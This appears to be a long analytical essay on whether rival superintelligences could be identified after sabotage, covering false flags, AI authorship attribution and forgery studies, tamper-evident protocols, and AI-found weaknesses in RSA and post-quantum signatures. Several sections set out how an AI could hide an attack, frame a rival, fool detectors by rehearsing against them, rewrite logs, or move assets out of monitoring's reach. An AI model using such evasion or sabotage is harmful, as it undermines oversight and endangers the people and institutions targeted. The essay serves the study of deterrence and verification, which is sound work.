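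Blagden suggests a test for false flags. A party that has been framed can give up the benefit of the attack, which a guilty party would be reluctant to do. For example, if sabotage had set A's project back by a month and B was the suspect, B could pause its own project for a month. But if C had framed B, C would then have gained a month on both of them, so the test could increase the incentive to frame B. A guilty B might also accept a month's delay to avoid retaliation.

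### Would a superintelligence need accomplices?

In the cases Lieber and Press studied, investigators relied heavily on people who talked, whether to informants or on tapped phones. A nuclear plot needs many people who might talk. The American Physical Society and AAAS list the terrorists, specialists who can build or use a bomb, a state that supplies the material (perhaps unknowingly), and intermediaries who provide money, transport and shelter. Some of them may take part only for the money, and the risk of being caught could deter them.

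If each accomplice has a 2% chance of giving the plot away, a plot with 50 people has a 64% chance of exposure, while one with three people has a 6% chance. AI already lets lone hackers do the work of a team, and a superintelligence could do the planning, research and hacking with copies of itself, which might have no reason to confess and no need to use a phone.

This nearly defeats the claim that large operations leave more evidence, if the attack is carried out entirely on computers. It only narrows the claim for attacks that need a laboratory, a factory or a shipment, because the physical work could still leave traces. Even if a superintelligence hired people who didn't know what they were working on, they could later describe the job to investigators.

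The list of suspects may also stop shrinking as attacks become more severe. If every rival is a superintelligence, all of them may be capable of even the worst attack, so its severity would rule out only parties that nobody suspected.

### Weapons that spread by themselves

An attacker using ordinary explosives usually needs more bombs, more helpers or a better target to kill ten times as many people, and each gives investigators more to find. A contagious disease spreads without further work by the attacker, so its release leaves the same evidence whether the outbreak dies out after ten cases or reaches ten million. The additional patients carry copies of the organism's genome, but these reveal almost nothing about its designer that the first few copies didn't.

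For such weapons, more harm does not mean more evidence. The victim of a larger attack will still spend more on the investigation, but money can't recover evidence that has disappeared. Years of effort have not settled the dispute over the origin of COVID-19, for example. If the surviving evidence is enough to identify the culprit in only 30% of cases, even an unlimited budget can't raise the attribution rate above 30%.

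Self-spreading computer code is a partial exception, because each new infection is another chance for somebody to notice it. Researchers discovered Stuxnet, for example, on a customer's computer. But wider spread doesn't necessarily help investigators find out who wrote the code.

### Attackers that make no demands

Blagden's claim that an attacker must reveal its interests applies only to coercion, as he says himself. A superintelligence that wants to eliminate a rival, rather than change its behaviour, has no demands to make, so the claim doesn't cover it. Blagden also accepts that people who hack for enjoyment may be truly anonymous, but he is reassured that they usually lack the means to cause mass casualties. A superintelligence trying to eliminate a rival could have those means.

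The victim, or whoever investigates on its behalf, could still ask who benefits. This helps little if each superintelligence would be safer without the others, because every survivor then had a motive. Investigators might learn more from what the survivors do next. A rival that immediately seized A's data centres would look guilty, although an innocent one might do the same to keep others from taking them. The argument from coercion therefore fails when the attacker makes no demand, but the lack of a demand doesn't change the physical evidence or how hard investigators work.

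### When the attack removes the investigator

The terrorist attacks in Lieber and Press's data all left the victim's government able to investigate. Blagden acknowledges that a cyberattack could disable the victim's means of retaliation, as Wohlstetter feared a nuclear strike might, but he thinks an attacker would find it hard to be sure of this in advance.

Attribution may therefore improve with the size of an attack while the chance of retaliation falls. In this invented example, the identification rates come from the terrorism data:

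| Attack | Victim can still investigate and retaliate | Attacker identified, if so | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Large | 90% | 73% | 66% |
| Crippling | 30% | 97% | 29% |

Suppose that retaliation inflicts a loss of 100, that an innocent party suffers it 5% of the time, and that the small, large and crippling attacks are worth 10, 30 and 60 to the attacker. The small attack raises the attacker's expected loss from retaliation by 35 and the large one raises it by 61, which deters both. The crippling attack raises it by only 24, so it goes ahead. A rival that wants to attack then has a reason to do as much damage as it can.

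If the victim can't investigate an attack, others could. Fallout from a nuclear explosion drifts across borders, so laboratories in many countries could analyse it, and allies might retaliate on the victim's behalf. But if an attack destroyed a superintelligence, much of the evidence could be destroyed with its hardware, and the parties best able to examine the remains might be its rivals, including the attacker. The argument that larger attacks are easier to trace and deter therefore fails for the very largest attacks, unless evidence and a means of retaliation survive elsewhere. Smaller attacks could still damage the victim's ability to investigate, but this would only make them less likely to be traced, and an attacker that misjudged its chances would face a victim with a strong motive to find it.

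## Would superintelligent forensics beat superintelligent concealment?

When evidence survives an attack and somebody is left to examine it, attribution depends on the attacker's skill at disguise and the investigator's skill at seeing through it. Superintelligence could improve both. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI might find nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers that are now hard to locate, but might also generate elaborate deceptions that hide what a state is doing. They leave open which would prevail.

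### The case for the investigator

A superintelligent investigator could draw on far more evidence than any human team. It could keep complete logs of its own machines and compare them with satellite images, seismic readings, payments and electricity use from around the world. Defenders also shape the networks an attacker has to cross and can watch what happens on them, which Lohn counts among their advantages. A defender that designed its own data centres could make any intruder pass dozens of recording points.

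It could also use clues that people would ignore, such as tiny differences in how long a program waits between two steps. Take a trace that turns up in 51% of A's attacks and 49% of B's. By itself it is almost worthless. But if an attack can leave thousands of such traces, and they are independent, their effects add up. On average, checking for one moves the natural logarithm of the odds towards the right suspect by

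0.51 × ln(51/49) + 0.49 × ln(49/51) = 0.0008.

Going from even odds to 99% certainty means raising the natural log of the odds by 4.6. If each trace adds about 0.0008 on average, about 5,700 traces would typically be enough. A superintelligence might be able to weigh that many nearly worthless clues together, which no human detective could do.

The investigator could also simulate the attack many times with each rival as the attacker and see which simulations leave traces like the real ones, much as nuclear analysts model different bombs to see which would have produced the debris. This could expose a forgery whose parts don't fit together, like the copied record in Olympic Destroyer. The investigator might also have a detailed model of each rival's aims, habits and appetite for risk. Even before looking at any evidence, it would then have a better estimate of who was likely to attack.

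### The case for the attacker

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gives four reasons why deterrence might fail. AI might produce a breakthrough that prevents the United States from responding to an attack. It might make crises escalate faster, or slip out of human control and ignore threats. The fourth reason is that "confident attribution becomes impossible". At present, nobody could expect to get away with a nuclear attack on the United States, because of launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics. AI could lead to weapons that are much harder to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or diseases that take effect long after their release, and to disinformation that hides the culprit. The paper covers this in two short paragraphs and doesn't estimate how likely it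 is, so it is better evidence that specialists take the danger seriously than that it will happen.

Elsewhere in the paper they complain that developers train AI on the methods used to detect malicious behaviour, which they compare to giving an adversary one's war plans. An attacker with a copy of the investigator's tools can test a disguise on them and revise it until the tools identify somebody else as the attacker. Each attempt takes little effort, and only one has to work. The investigator can also practise on attacks it invents, but the attacker can choose a method the investigator hasn't practised on.

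An attacker can also fabricate records. It might alter the victim's logs, or spend months building a false record of an innocent rival preparing to attack. If it attacks through hijacked machines, as in Lynn's example, it may not need to forge anything.

### What is a signature worth?

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Let A and B be equally likely suspects. A's attacks carry a certain signature, such as an unusual way of structuring code, with probability 0.9, and B can fake it with probability m. Finding the signature then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/m:

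| B's chance of faking the signature (m) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that A did it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.09 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.45 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 50% |

Raising the 0.9 to 1 would hardly change these results, which depend almost entirely on m. A signature is therefore valuable if it is hard to copy, even if A doesn't always leave it.

Several weak signatures can substitute for one strong one. Five independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply the odds by 32, which raises the probability that A is responsible from 50% to 97%. B would fake all five in only about 2% of its attacks. Because A seldom leaves a signature out, one missing clue would lower the probability that A was responsible to 74%, and two would make B the more likely culprit, at 79%.

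B therefore has to fake all five signatures or make them depend on each other. Perhaps all five come from A's toolkit, which leaves them together in 90% of A's attacks, and B has a 45% chance of stealing a copy. Finding all five is then no more informative than finding one, and the probability that A did it is 67%. An investigator who mistakenly treated them as independent would be 97% sure it was A. More computing power doesn't correct this error unless it reveals that the signatures have a common source.

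So far A has made no effort to hide. If A removed its signature from all but 1% of its attacks, while B still faked it in 45% of its own, an attack with the signature would be 98% likely to be B's. But A could exploit that reasoning by leaving its signature on purpose and claiming that somebody had framed it.

If A and B can both leave or omit the signature freely, and each wants the other to get the blame, this bluffing is stable only when both leave the signature equally often, and then it is no evidence of which one attacked. Whenever the signature counts against A, A gains by leaving it less often and B by faking it more often, and whenever it counts in A's favour, they gain by doing the opposite. A trace is therefore good evidence against A only if A, however hard it tries to avoid doing so, leaves the trace more often than B can fake it.

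### When no intelligence is enough

If each possible finding is just as probable no matter who attacked, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. Investigators may still have good reasons to suspect one rival, such as its motives, but examining the evidence adds none. A superintelligence would learn no more from it than a person would, because the evidence contains no information about who attacked.

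The same reasoning gives a limit for less perfect disguises. With two equally likely suspects, the best possible investigator names the right one with probability

(1 + D)/2,

where D is the largest difference between the suspects in the probability of any finding or group of findings. A single signature that A leaves 90% of the time and B fakes 45% of the time has a D of 0.45, so nobody could be right more than 72.5% of the time. If B's imitation were perfect, D would be zero and the best investigator could only toss a coin.

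An experiment on scientific papers comes close to this limit. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave an AI model the title and abstract of a paper and asked which of five researchers in the same field had written it. The model ranked the right one first 42% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Twenty human researchers were right only 11% of the time, so chance is a better baseline for judging the model than human performance.

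They then had one model refine another's answers over several rounds. At the same confidence setting, its shortlists became longer but included the real author less often, 54% of the time instead of 61%. Gloire and Mitra attribute this to the lack of new information after the first round. The similarity of the candidates mattered more. The shortlist included the author 84% of the time when the other candidates came from unrelated fields, but only about 51% when their research overlapped closely. Rival superintelligences with similar designs and training might be just as hard to tell apart.

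An attacker would find the limit hard to reach in practice, because it has to match its rival in everything the investigator can observe. Even if each mismatch is tiny, thousands of them could still identify the attacker.

### Who wrote this?

The best current evidence on machine attribution concerns text and code. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to name the author of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The organisers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

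In another case, the model identified a reviewer for the journal *Nature Sustainability* by combining three clues that each fit many people but together fit few. The reviewer had mentioned being mainly a wellbeing researcher, held a specialist view about long-run economic growth, and used British spelling with slightly foreign syntax.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how such clues accumulate. They split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match the profiles. With 90% of its matches correct, their system matched 3% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both profiles, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

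They also searched about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles, after removing names and links. At a setting where 99% of its matches were right, the system found 45% of the people. An older method that compared attributes such as employers and programming languages found 0.1%.

In a third test, they estimated that if only one search in 10,000 had a right answer, their system could still find 9% of those answers, and 90% of its matches would be right. The test was too small to confirm this. The estimate requires the system to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the people who had no match, and the test included only about 5,000 of them. Even with no errors among 5,000, the true error rate could be as high as 0.06%, in which case fewer than 2% of the matches would be right. Investigators of rare attacks have the same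 difficulty, because they can seldom test their methods on enough innocent cases.

Code can also reveal who wrote it. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave AI models one code sample from each of 500 C++ programmers, then asked which of them had written another piece. The models compared candidates in a knockout tournament and picked the right one up to 65% of the time, against 0.2% for guessing. Among 686 Java programmers, they reached 68.7%.

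AI systems also leave signatures in their writing. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories and articles. Fable 5.2 named the right company for almost every text from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from the other eight companies. It identified the exact model for just one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, usually naming an older model from the same company.

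It also mistook nearly all the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, although it had recognised most texts by the two previous Kimi models. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, which would explain the resemblance. A superintelligence that learned from a rival's outputs might likewise leave traces that point to the rival, without meaning to frame it.

### How well does a disguise work?

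Ordinary rewriting hides some authors better than others. Desai and colleagues asked an AI model to make each author's style less recognisable while keeping the meaning. For private reviews by six researchers, the share of authors that two models could name fell from about 41% to 15%. Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, but only from 35% to 31% on scientific papers, since a paper's subject and arguments survive a change of wording.

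Rehearsing a disguise works much better. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built an AI agent to judge whether a particular journalist had written a news article. It scored 0.827 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.5. Simple paraphrasing reduced the score to 0.762, and rewriting guided by the agent's own explanations reduced it to 0.561, close to guessing. Because the same agent helped design the disguise and was then used to test it, the result shows what an attacker could do with the investigator's tools, but not how well an attacker would do without them.

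Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, tested false flags, which hide the source of a text and also implicate a rival. Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarised the same documents, and classifiers identified the right model 85.9% of the time. The researchers then trained a small model to rewrite each summary so that it looked like the work of a chosen rival. They trained it against their own classifier, without access to the ones used in the final test. Those classifiers attributed the rewritten summaries to the chosen rival 60.8% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the best earlier method.

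Based on their numbers, forgery can greatly weaken good evidence. If the classifiers' ordinary errors are spread evenly over the three wrong models, they name each one about 4.7% of the time. With two equally likely suspects, a verdict of "Claude" would then mean a 95% chance that Claude wrote the text. That chance would drop to 59% if the other suspect would have forged Claude's style.

The forger had favourable conditions, because it had practised with texts by the same four models. Its success also varied greatly by target. It could pass a text off as Claude's 70% of the time for news, but only 5% of the time for summaries of scientific papers. When the researchers added a fifth model to the classifiers' options, that 70% fell to 41%.

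Other work on imitating human authors reaches mixed conclusions. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that asking a language model to impersonate someone isn't enough to fool existing tests. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) agrees with an earlier study that AI impersonation undermines the idea of a stable, hard-to-forge fingerprint. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest how both could be right, since their trained forger succeeded far more often than general-purpose models that only followed instructions.

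Knowing an author well makes it easier both to recognize their writing and to forge it. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the account name and the forum. For 45% of the accounts that it knew well and could normally identify, the model then mistook at least one of its own imitations for a real comment. It never made this mistake with accounts it neither knew nor could identify. If superintelligences kept detailed models of each other to help trace attacks, they could use the same models to frame each other.

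### From texts to superintelligences

These experiments show that ordinary behaviour contains many identifying clues, that machines can combine them, and that rehearsal can defeat a detector. They don't show which side would win between superintelligences, because most of the reviewers and forum users weren't trying to hide from such tools, and the forgers faced detectors that didn't adapt to them.

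A saboteur also has more freedom to disguise its work than a writer, who has to preserve the meaning of the text. The saboteur only has to cause the damage, so it can choose a method unlike any of its earlier work. But an attack may affect machines, power supplies and people, and leave many more kinds of evidence than a page of text.

The most worrying result for an investigator is that Fable 5.2 rarely identified unfamiliar writers. It named the reviewer for 76% of the conference reviews by researchers it rated as very familiar, but for none of those by researchers it rated as unknown. Raising its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its success on Reddit accounts it knew slightly from 8% to 38%, but its success on unfamiliar accounts stayed at zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. Genetic engineering attribution has the same weakness when the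 designer's laboratory is missing from the database. A superintelligence that had kept its work secret might be as hard to recognise as a writer who had published nothing.

### What decides the contest?

A lead in capability would matter most. An attacker may need only one flaw to break in, but to stay hidden it must not miss any trace that the investigator could use. Suppose an attack could leave 20 independent kinds of trace. If the attacker had a 5% chance of overlooking each, it would have a 64% chance of overlooking at least one. That chance would fall to 10% for a more capable attacker that overlooked each with probability 0.5%, while an attacker that overlooked each with probability 20% would almost always miss at least one. The investigator must also recognise the trace, and an investigator far less capable than the attacker may not know that such a trace exists.

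Small leads already make a difference. Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and identified the people behind almost twice as many Reddit accounts. Generous and colleagues think that a lead of several months in AI could bring a massive strategic advantage, which might include the ability to attack without being identified. But leaving no trace can also point to the leader. Suppose A and B are the only suspects and equally likely at first, and A would leave no trace in 10% of its attacks and B in 90%. If an attack leaves no trace, B is 90% likely to be guilty. To avoid this, B would have to make the kinds of mistakes A makes.

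Control of the sensors could offset a lead in capability. An attacker that can rewrite all the victim's logs can make them fit any story. Stuxnet, for example, hid its sabotage by replaying recordings of normal pressure. If five parties kept separate records and the attacker had an independent 80% chance of corrupting each, it would corrupt all five in only about a third of its attacks. In the rest, the records would disagree, which would reveal the tampering but not always who did it. The victim would also have to trust the other parties, some of whom might be suspects, though signed records and inspections agreed in advance could help.

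An attacker can't recall physical traces such as fallout, seismic waves, radio signals and heat once they have left the scene. These traces reach instruments that belong to many different parties, and later hacking can't remove them. They remain useful evidence even if the attacker bluffs, since an attacker often can't choose whether to leave them. They help the investigator identify the attacker if they differ between suspects, as the isotopes in bomb fuel may. A seismic wave usually shows what happened and when, but not who caused it. An attacker that understood this would prefer attacks carried out entirely by software, or with materials that everybody has.

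Time helps the investigator as long as the evidence lasts, because an attacker has to settle on its disguise before the attack, while investigators can keep improving their tools for years. Researchers who wrote anonymous reviews in 2020 could not test them on a model from 2026. Investigators worked out what Fast16 did only years after finding it. Even a superintelligence that could fool every existing detector would have to consider what later detectors might find in the same records.

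Later discovery deters an attacker only if the victim will still be able to punish it. Suppose an attack gains the attacker 10, retaliation would make it lose 50, and it would face mistaken retaliation 5% of the time even if it were innocent. If the victim has a 20% chance of identifying the attacker within a week and always retaliates when it does, attacking increases the attacker's expected loss by 7.5, which is less than it gains. Suppose there is also a 60% chance that better forensics identify the attacker years later. If the victim then has a 20% chance of still being able to retaliate, the increase in expected loss rises to 13.5, enough to deter the attack. If that chance is only 5%, because the attack has permanently weakened the victim, the increase is 9 and the attacker goes ahead, even though it will probably be identified eventually.

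## Can evidence of guilt be built in before an attack?

Investigators who start after an attack depend on whatever traces the attacker left, and they may identify the attacker too late to punish it. Rivals could instead agree beforehand on procedures under which cheating produces proof of guilt. Cryptographers have designed such procedures for joint calculations, where every step is a message that has to follow known rules. Such rules are harder to apply to laboratories, bomb factories and data centres, and AI has begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind many of the proofs.

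### A check that a cheater can't prepare for

Suppose A and B have agreed on a limit on their combined computing power. They want to check that they are within it without either revealing its own figure. Cryptographers call this secure multiparty computation, in which parties that distrust each other calculate something from their private data and each learns only the result. Fast protocols for this existed, but they assumed that everyone would follow the rules. Protocols that could withstand any kind of cheating were much slower.

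*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) presents a protocol for dealing with "covert adversaries", who are willing to cheat only if they expect to get away with it. Aumann and Lindell think this describes many companies and politicians. Cheating remains possible under the protocol, but the honest party will detect any attempt with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor, ε.

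In their protocol, A turns the calculation into a scrambled circuit, which B can run without learning A's figure. A dishonest A could build a circuit that gives a wrong answer or reveals B's figure, so A has to build two circuits. B picks one at random for A to unlock, checks it, and uses the other for the calculation. If A has rigged one, B has a 50% chance of checking it. With ten circuits, B can check nine, which raises the chance of finding a single rigged one to 90%.

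An attacker can often test a disguise against the investigator's own tools beforehand, but that doesn't help A here. Even if A knows exactly how B will check the circuits, it has to build them before B chooses which ones to check. Aumann and Lindell considered instead detecting cheaters by statistical differences between their messages and honest ones. They rejected this because honest parties might have no practical way to spot the differences, and a cheater that knew the tests could evade them.

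The guarantee applies to each attempt to cheat. If ε is 1/2, a party that cheats in only 1% of its calculations has a 0.5% chance of exposure in each calculation, but a 63% chance over 200 calculations.

### How many circuits does deterrence take?

Asharov and Orlandi (2012), in *Calling out Cheaters*, work out how large ε has to be. Let g be what A gains by cheating successfully, and l what it loses if B catches it, both compared with playing honestly. Honesty pays better when

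ε > g / (g + l).

Suppose A would gain 10 by cheating successfully and lose 50 if exposed. Then ε must exceed 10/60, or 17%, so two circuits are more than enough. The condition used for retaliation, (p − q) × c > b, would require p to exceed 20% even with q at zero. The threshold is lower here because a cheater that B catches learns nothing about B's data, whereas a saboteur keeps its gain even if the victim later identifies it. The protocol therefore deters partly by denying the gain, as well as by punishment. It also keeps q at zero, because no party that follows the rules is ever accused.

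Now suppose that only B finds out, and that A loses just 5 when B stops trusting it. Then ε must exceed 10/15, or about 67%. Three circuits give exactly 10/15, so B would need four. If B could prove A's guilt to everybody and A lost 50 again, two circuits would be enough.

### A certificate that outsiders can check

B has no such proof in the original protocol. B could have invented the whole exchange, and an outsider couldn't tell an invented record from a real one. A can therefore deny everything. Asharov and Orlandi point out that a powerful company may have little to fear from a citizen who accuses it without proof.

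In their version, B gets a certificate of A's cheating that anyone can check, and nobody can produce a valid certificate against a party that followed the rules. This relies on digital signatures. Each party has a private key for signing messages and publicly registers a matching key for checking its signatures. If A signs a message that breaks the rules, the signed message is evidence against A.

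Signing everything isn't enough. If A saw that B had picked the rigged circuit to check, A could stop replying and blame a bad connection, leaving B with a suspicion but no certificate. Asharov and Orlandi prevent this with oblivious transfer. A supplies signed answers to every choice B could make, but B can open only the answer to its actual choice, and A never learns which one. A therefore has to decide whether to risk exposure before it knows whether B will catch it.

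A second difficulty is that B might have to publish its own secrets to prove that A cheated. Asharov and Orlandi designed the certificate to reveal nothing about B's data. Their protocol takes roughly 1/ε times as long as one that is secure only if everyone follows the rules, so about twice as long when ε is 1/2. The certificate adds little overhead, and Kolesnikov and Malozemoff (2015) reduced it further in *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free*.

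Later protocols can handle more than two parties. In *Multiparty Computation with Covert Security and Public Verifiability*, Scholl, Simkin and Siniscalchi (2022) built protocols that provide public proof of cheating even if all the parties but one are corrupt. *Efficient compiler to covert security with public verifiability* describes a general method for converting simpler protocols so that even an outsider can identify the cheaters once the protocol detects an attack. If a victim had several suspects, the proof would identify the culprit, so the victim would not have to tell them apart by their habits.

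Groups of machines that keep a shared record can identify rule-breakers more simply. Suppose there are 100 machines, a decision needs 67 signatures, and no machine may sign two contradictory decisions. If two contradictory decisions each have 67 signatures, the 100 machines have produced 134 signatures, so at least 34 of them signed both. Anyone can see which ones by comparing the two lists. A machine that sends no messages leaves no such proof, since a cut cable would have the same effect.

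Each of these proofs shows that somebody used a particular private key to break a rule, but not who used it. If C has stolen B's key, the certificate will name B, just as a thief's use of a stolen AI access key appears under the owner's name. The proofs also cover only the steps of the protocol. B could follow every rule of the joint calculation while its agents tampered with A's cooling system.

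### Records of DNA, bombs and chips

Companies that make DNA to order could keep signed records of each sequence, its buyer and the date. If an engineered pathogen appeared, investigators could search these records for a match. To protect their customers' secrets, the companies could replace the sequences with digital fingerprints, short codes that change completely if anything in the original changes. One mutation would make a fingerprint of a whole genome useless, so the companies would need to fingerprint short pieces. If mutations have altered 0.1% of a genome's letters, about 95% of its 50-letter pieces are still intact.

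A match would show who ordered the DNA, which is better evidence than a resemblance to a laboratory's style, but it wouldn't show who released the organism. The records would also fail to identify buyers with false identities, attackers that own a DNA synthesiser, and attackers that use natural strains, which nobody has to order. But if the records covered nearly every synthesiser in the world, an engineered organism without a matching order would point to the owners of the few synthesisers not covered.

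Reference libraries of nuclear material work only if the material's owners supply honest data. A state could deposit its measurements under seal, for investigators to open after an explosion. This would keep its secrets in the meantime and prevent it from changing the entries later. Inspectors could open a few entries at random to check them, much as B opens circuits. If a state had falsified 10 of its 100 entries and inspectors checked 20, they would have a 90% chance of catching at least one. If it had falsified only one, the chance would be 20%, and a state that planned to use a single batch of uranium would need to falsify only one. B can open nine circuits out of ten because they are disposable, but a state is unlikely to reveal nine-tenths of its nuclear secrets. Even if every entry is true, the library identifies only the maker of the material, who may not be the attacker.

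Computer chips could contain a tamper-resistant component that regularly signs a record containing the amount of computation the chip has done and a fingerprint of the program it ran. Such records could prove that B's chips had trained a model above an agreed size, or had run the program used in an attack. They would not show what B intended, or on whose behalf a customer had rented the chips.

Chip records could also help an innocent B clear itself, but they would have to cover nearly all its chips, whereas proving guilt requires records only from the chips used in the attack. If the attack needed 5% of B's computing power and B had declared 90% of its chips, clean records from those chips would not clear B, because the undeclared 10% could have run the attack.

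Signed logs have a different weakness, because an entry can be false when it is first written. If each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint. If A also sends its latest fingerprint to its rivals every hour, they can detect changes to anything more than an hour old. But a log of the recordings that Stuxnet replayed would still have carried valid signatures.

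Rivals who inspect each other's sites can look for things the records omit, but usually only where the host lets them go. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium. The inspectors could confirm that the declared material was still there, but they learned little about undeclared activity.

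### The attacker's dilemma

After the Irish Republican Army failed to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in Brighton in 1984, it warned that "we have only to be lucky once". Many people in national security and computer security reason the same way and conclude that attackers have the advantage and that rivals can live in peace only under a stronger power that enforces the rules.

An opposing argument is that many powers can coexist without such a ruler if attackers expect to be found out. A defender may need to stop every attack, but an attacker has to stay hidden at every stage, because being noticed once is enough to expose it. This is sometimes called the attacker's dilemma. Anyone involved can also reveal the attack, as Edward Snowden did with American surveillance programmes in 2013. Defenders can add to attackers' uncertainty by not revealing how much they can detect.

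On this view, companies, states or AI systems don't need a common ruler to deter attacks if attackers lose trade, allies or trust when exposed. Built-in evidence fits this argument because it can raise the attacker's risk of retaliation without raising an innocent party's. The argument is weaker for parties that are spiteful or misjudge their chances, because they may attack even when they stand to lose more than they gain. The others would have to be strong enough to withstand them.

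The main objection is that the argument depends on a limited territory that rivals can monitor, attacks that victims survive, and attackers that others can punish. A superintelligence might first move some of its assets out of reach, for example into factories underground or in space, and use them to build more. Suppose a hidden factory starts with 0.1% of its rivals' industrial capacity and doubles that capacity every two months, while theirs doubles every year. It would gain five doublings a year on them and need about ten to catch up, which would take about two years.

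Deterrence could fail well before then, even with perfect records of everything in view. In the first worked example of deterrence, attacking added 22.5 to the expected loss from retaliation, enough to deter an attack worth 10. If the attacker has hidden 60% of what retaliation could have destroyed, the added loss falls to 9, so the attack is worthwhile even though the evidence is as good as before. Backup copies of the superintelligence would have a similar effect.

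The objection seems right about a superintelligence that already has hidden, self-sufficient factories, but building them in secret may be difficult. Rocket launches are easy to see, an underground factory has to get rid of its heat, and the first hidden factories would need chips and machinery from suppliers that rivals could watch. Monitoring is therefore most likely to work early, before anyone can expand without outside supplies. It may also work for AI systems that fall short of superintelligence, and it could keep working if those systems agreed not to build a superintelligence and could check that everyone complied.

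### What if someone can forge the signatures?

Certificates, chip records and signed logs are convincing only as long as nobody can forge their signatures. Many systems sign with RSA, which uses a very large public number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who could find those primes could work out the private key and forge signatures. This gets harder as the number gets longer. Current systems generally use numbers of at least 2,048 bits, and 1,024-bit keys date from older systems.

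In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle processors to factor an 896-bit number, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Ivezic considers 2,048-bit numbers still out of reach of ordinary computers. The same month, another group forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key without finding the private key. Schneier (2026) explains that the group used a method from 2007, which works only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that RSA systems normally add. The forgery took 1,380 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 1,380 years. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that the method lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

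In November, two AI agents from Google DeepMind repeated this forgery with 391 core-years of computing, about 3.5 times less. In *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, Antipov (2026) attributes the saving mainly to better code and organisation rather than a new way of breaking RSA. The agents attacked a software imitation of a signing device, on a test problem known in advance. They did not recover the private key, and the researchers reported no attack on a working system.

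The attack also requires the signing device to answer about four billion requests containing data the attacker chooses. To frame B this way, C would need access to B's device. At 1,000 requests a second, the process would take 46 days, which B ought to notice. But C could collect the answers before deciding what to forge, so it could use a lapse in B's security to frame B much later.

DeepMind's work also weakens one common kind of padding, which no longer makes the attack harder if the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes that the device signs. The researchers checked only part of this attack and did not produce a complete forgery. For the shorter fingerprints that many systems sign, they estimated a new method would be about 1,600 times faster than the old one, but they have not run it at realistic sizes. The attack doesn't apply if the device computes each message's fingerprint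 itself.

A separate DeepMind result concerns factoring many 1,024-bit keys at once. After shared preparation that takes about as much work as breaking one key, each further key would take about 30 times less work. This would be a greater threat to evidence, because anyone who has a private key can forge any number of signatures without sending the owner a request. But nobody has implemented the method, and the estimated saving comes from a mathematical model. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, also reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

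On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They are withholding their methods and did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses make it easier to forge signatures, read secret messages or both. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

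The replacements may have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that was not yet in use. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude found the weakness in about 60 hours, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026). For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work needed to recover a key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of roughly 67 million, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. On 30 November, Anthropic also announced a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves. Independent cryptographers judged it impractical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The weaknesses announced on 5 December are unrelated to that attack.

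### Evidence that outlasts a broken code

The possibility of forgery can weaken a certificate even if nobody has forged one. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that B cheated, and that cheating produces a certificate half the time. If forgery is impossible, a certificate proves B's guilt. If an innocent B would face a forged certificate 5% of the time, a certificate raises the probability of guilt to only 71%. A guilty B could point to the announcements of 2026 and claim that somebody framed it.

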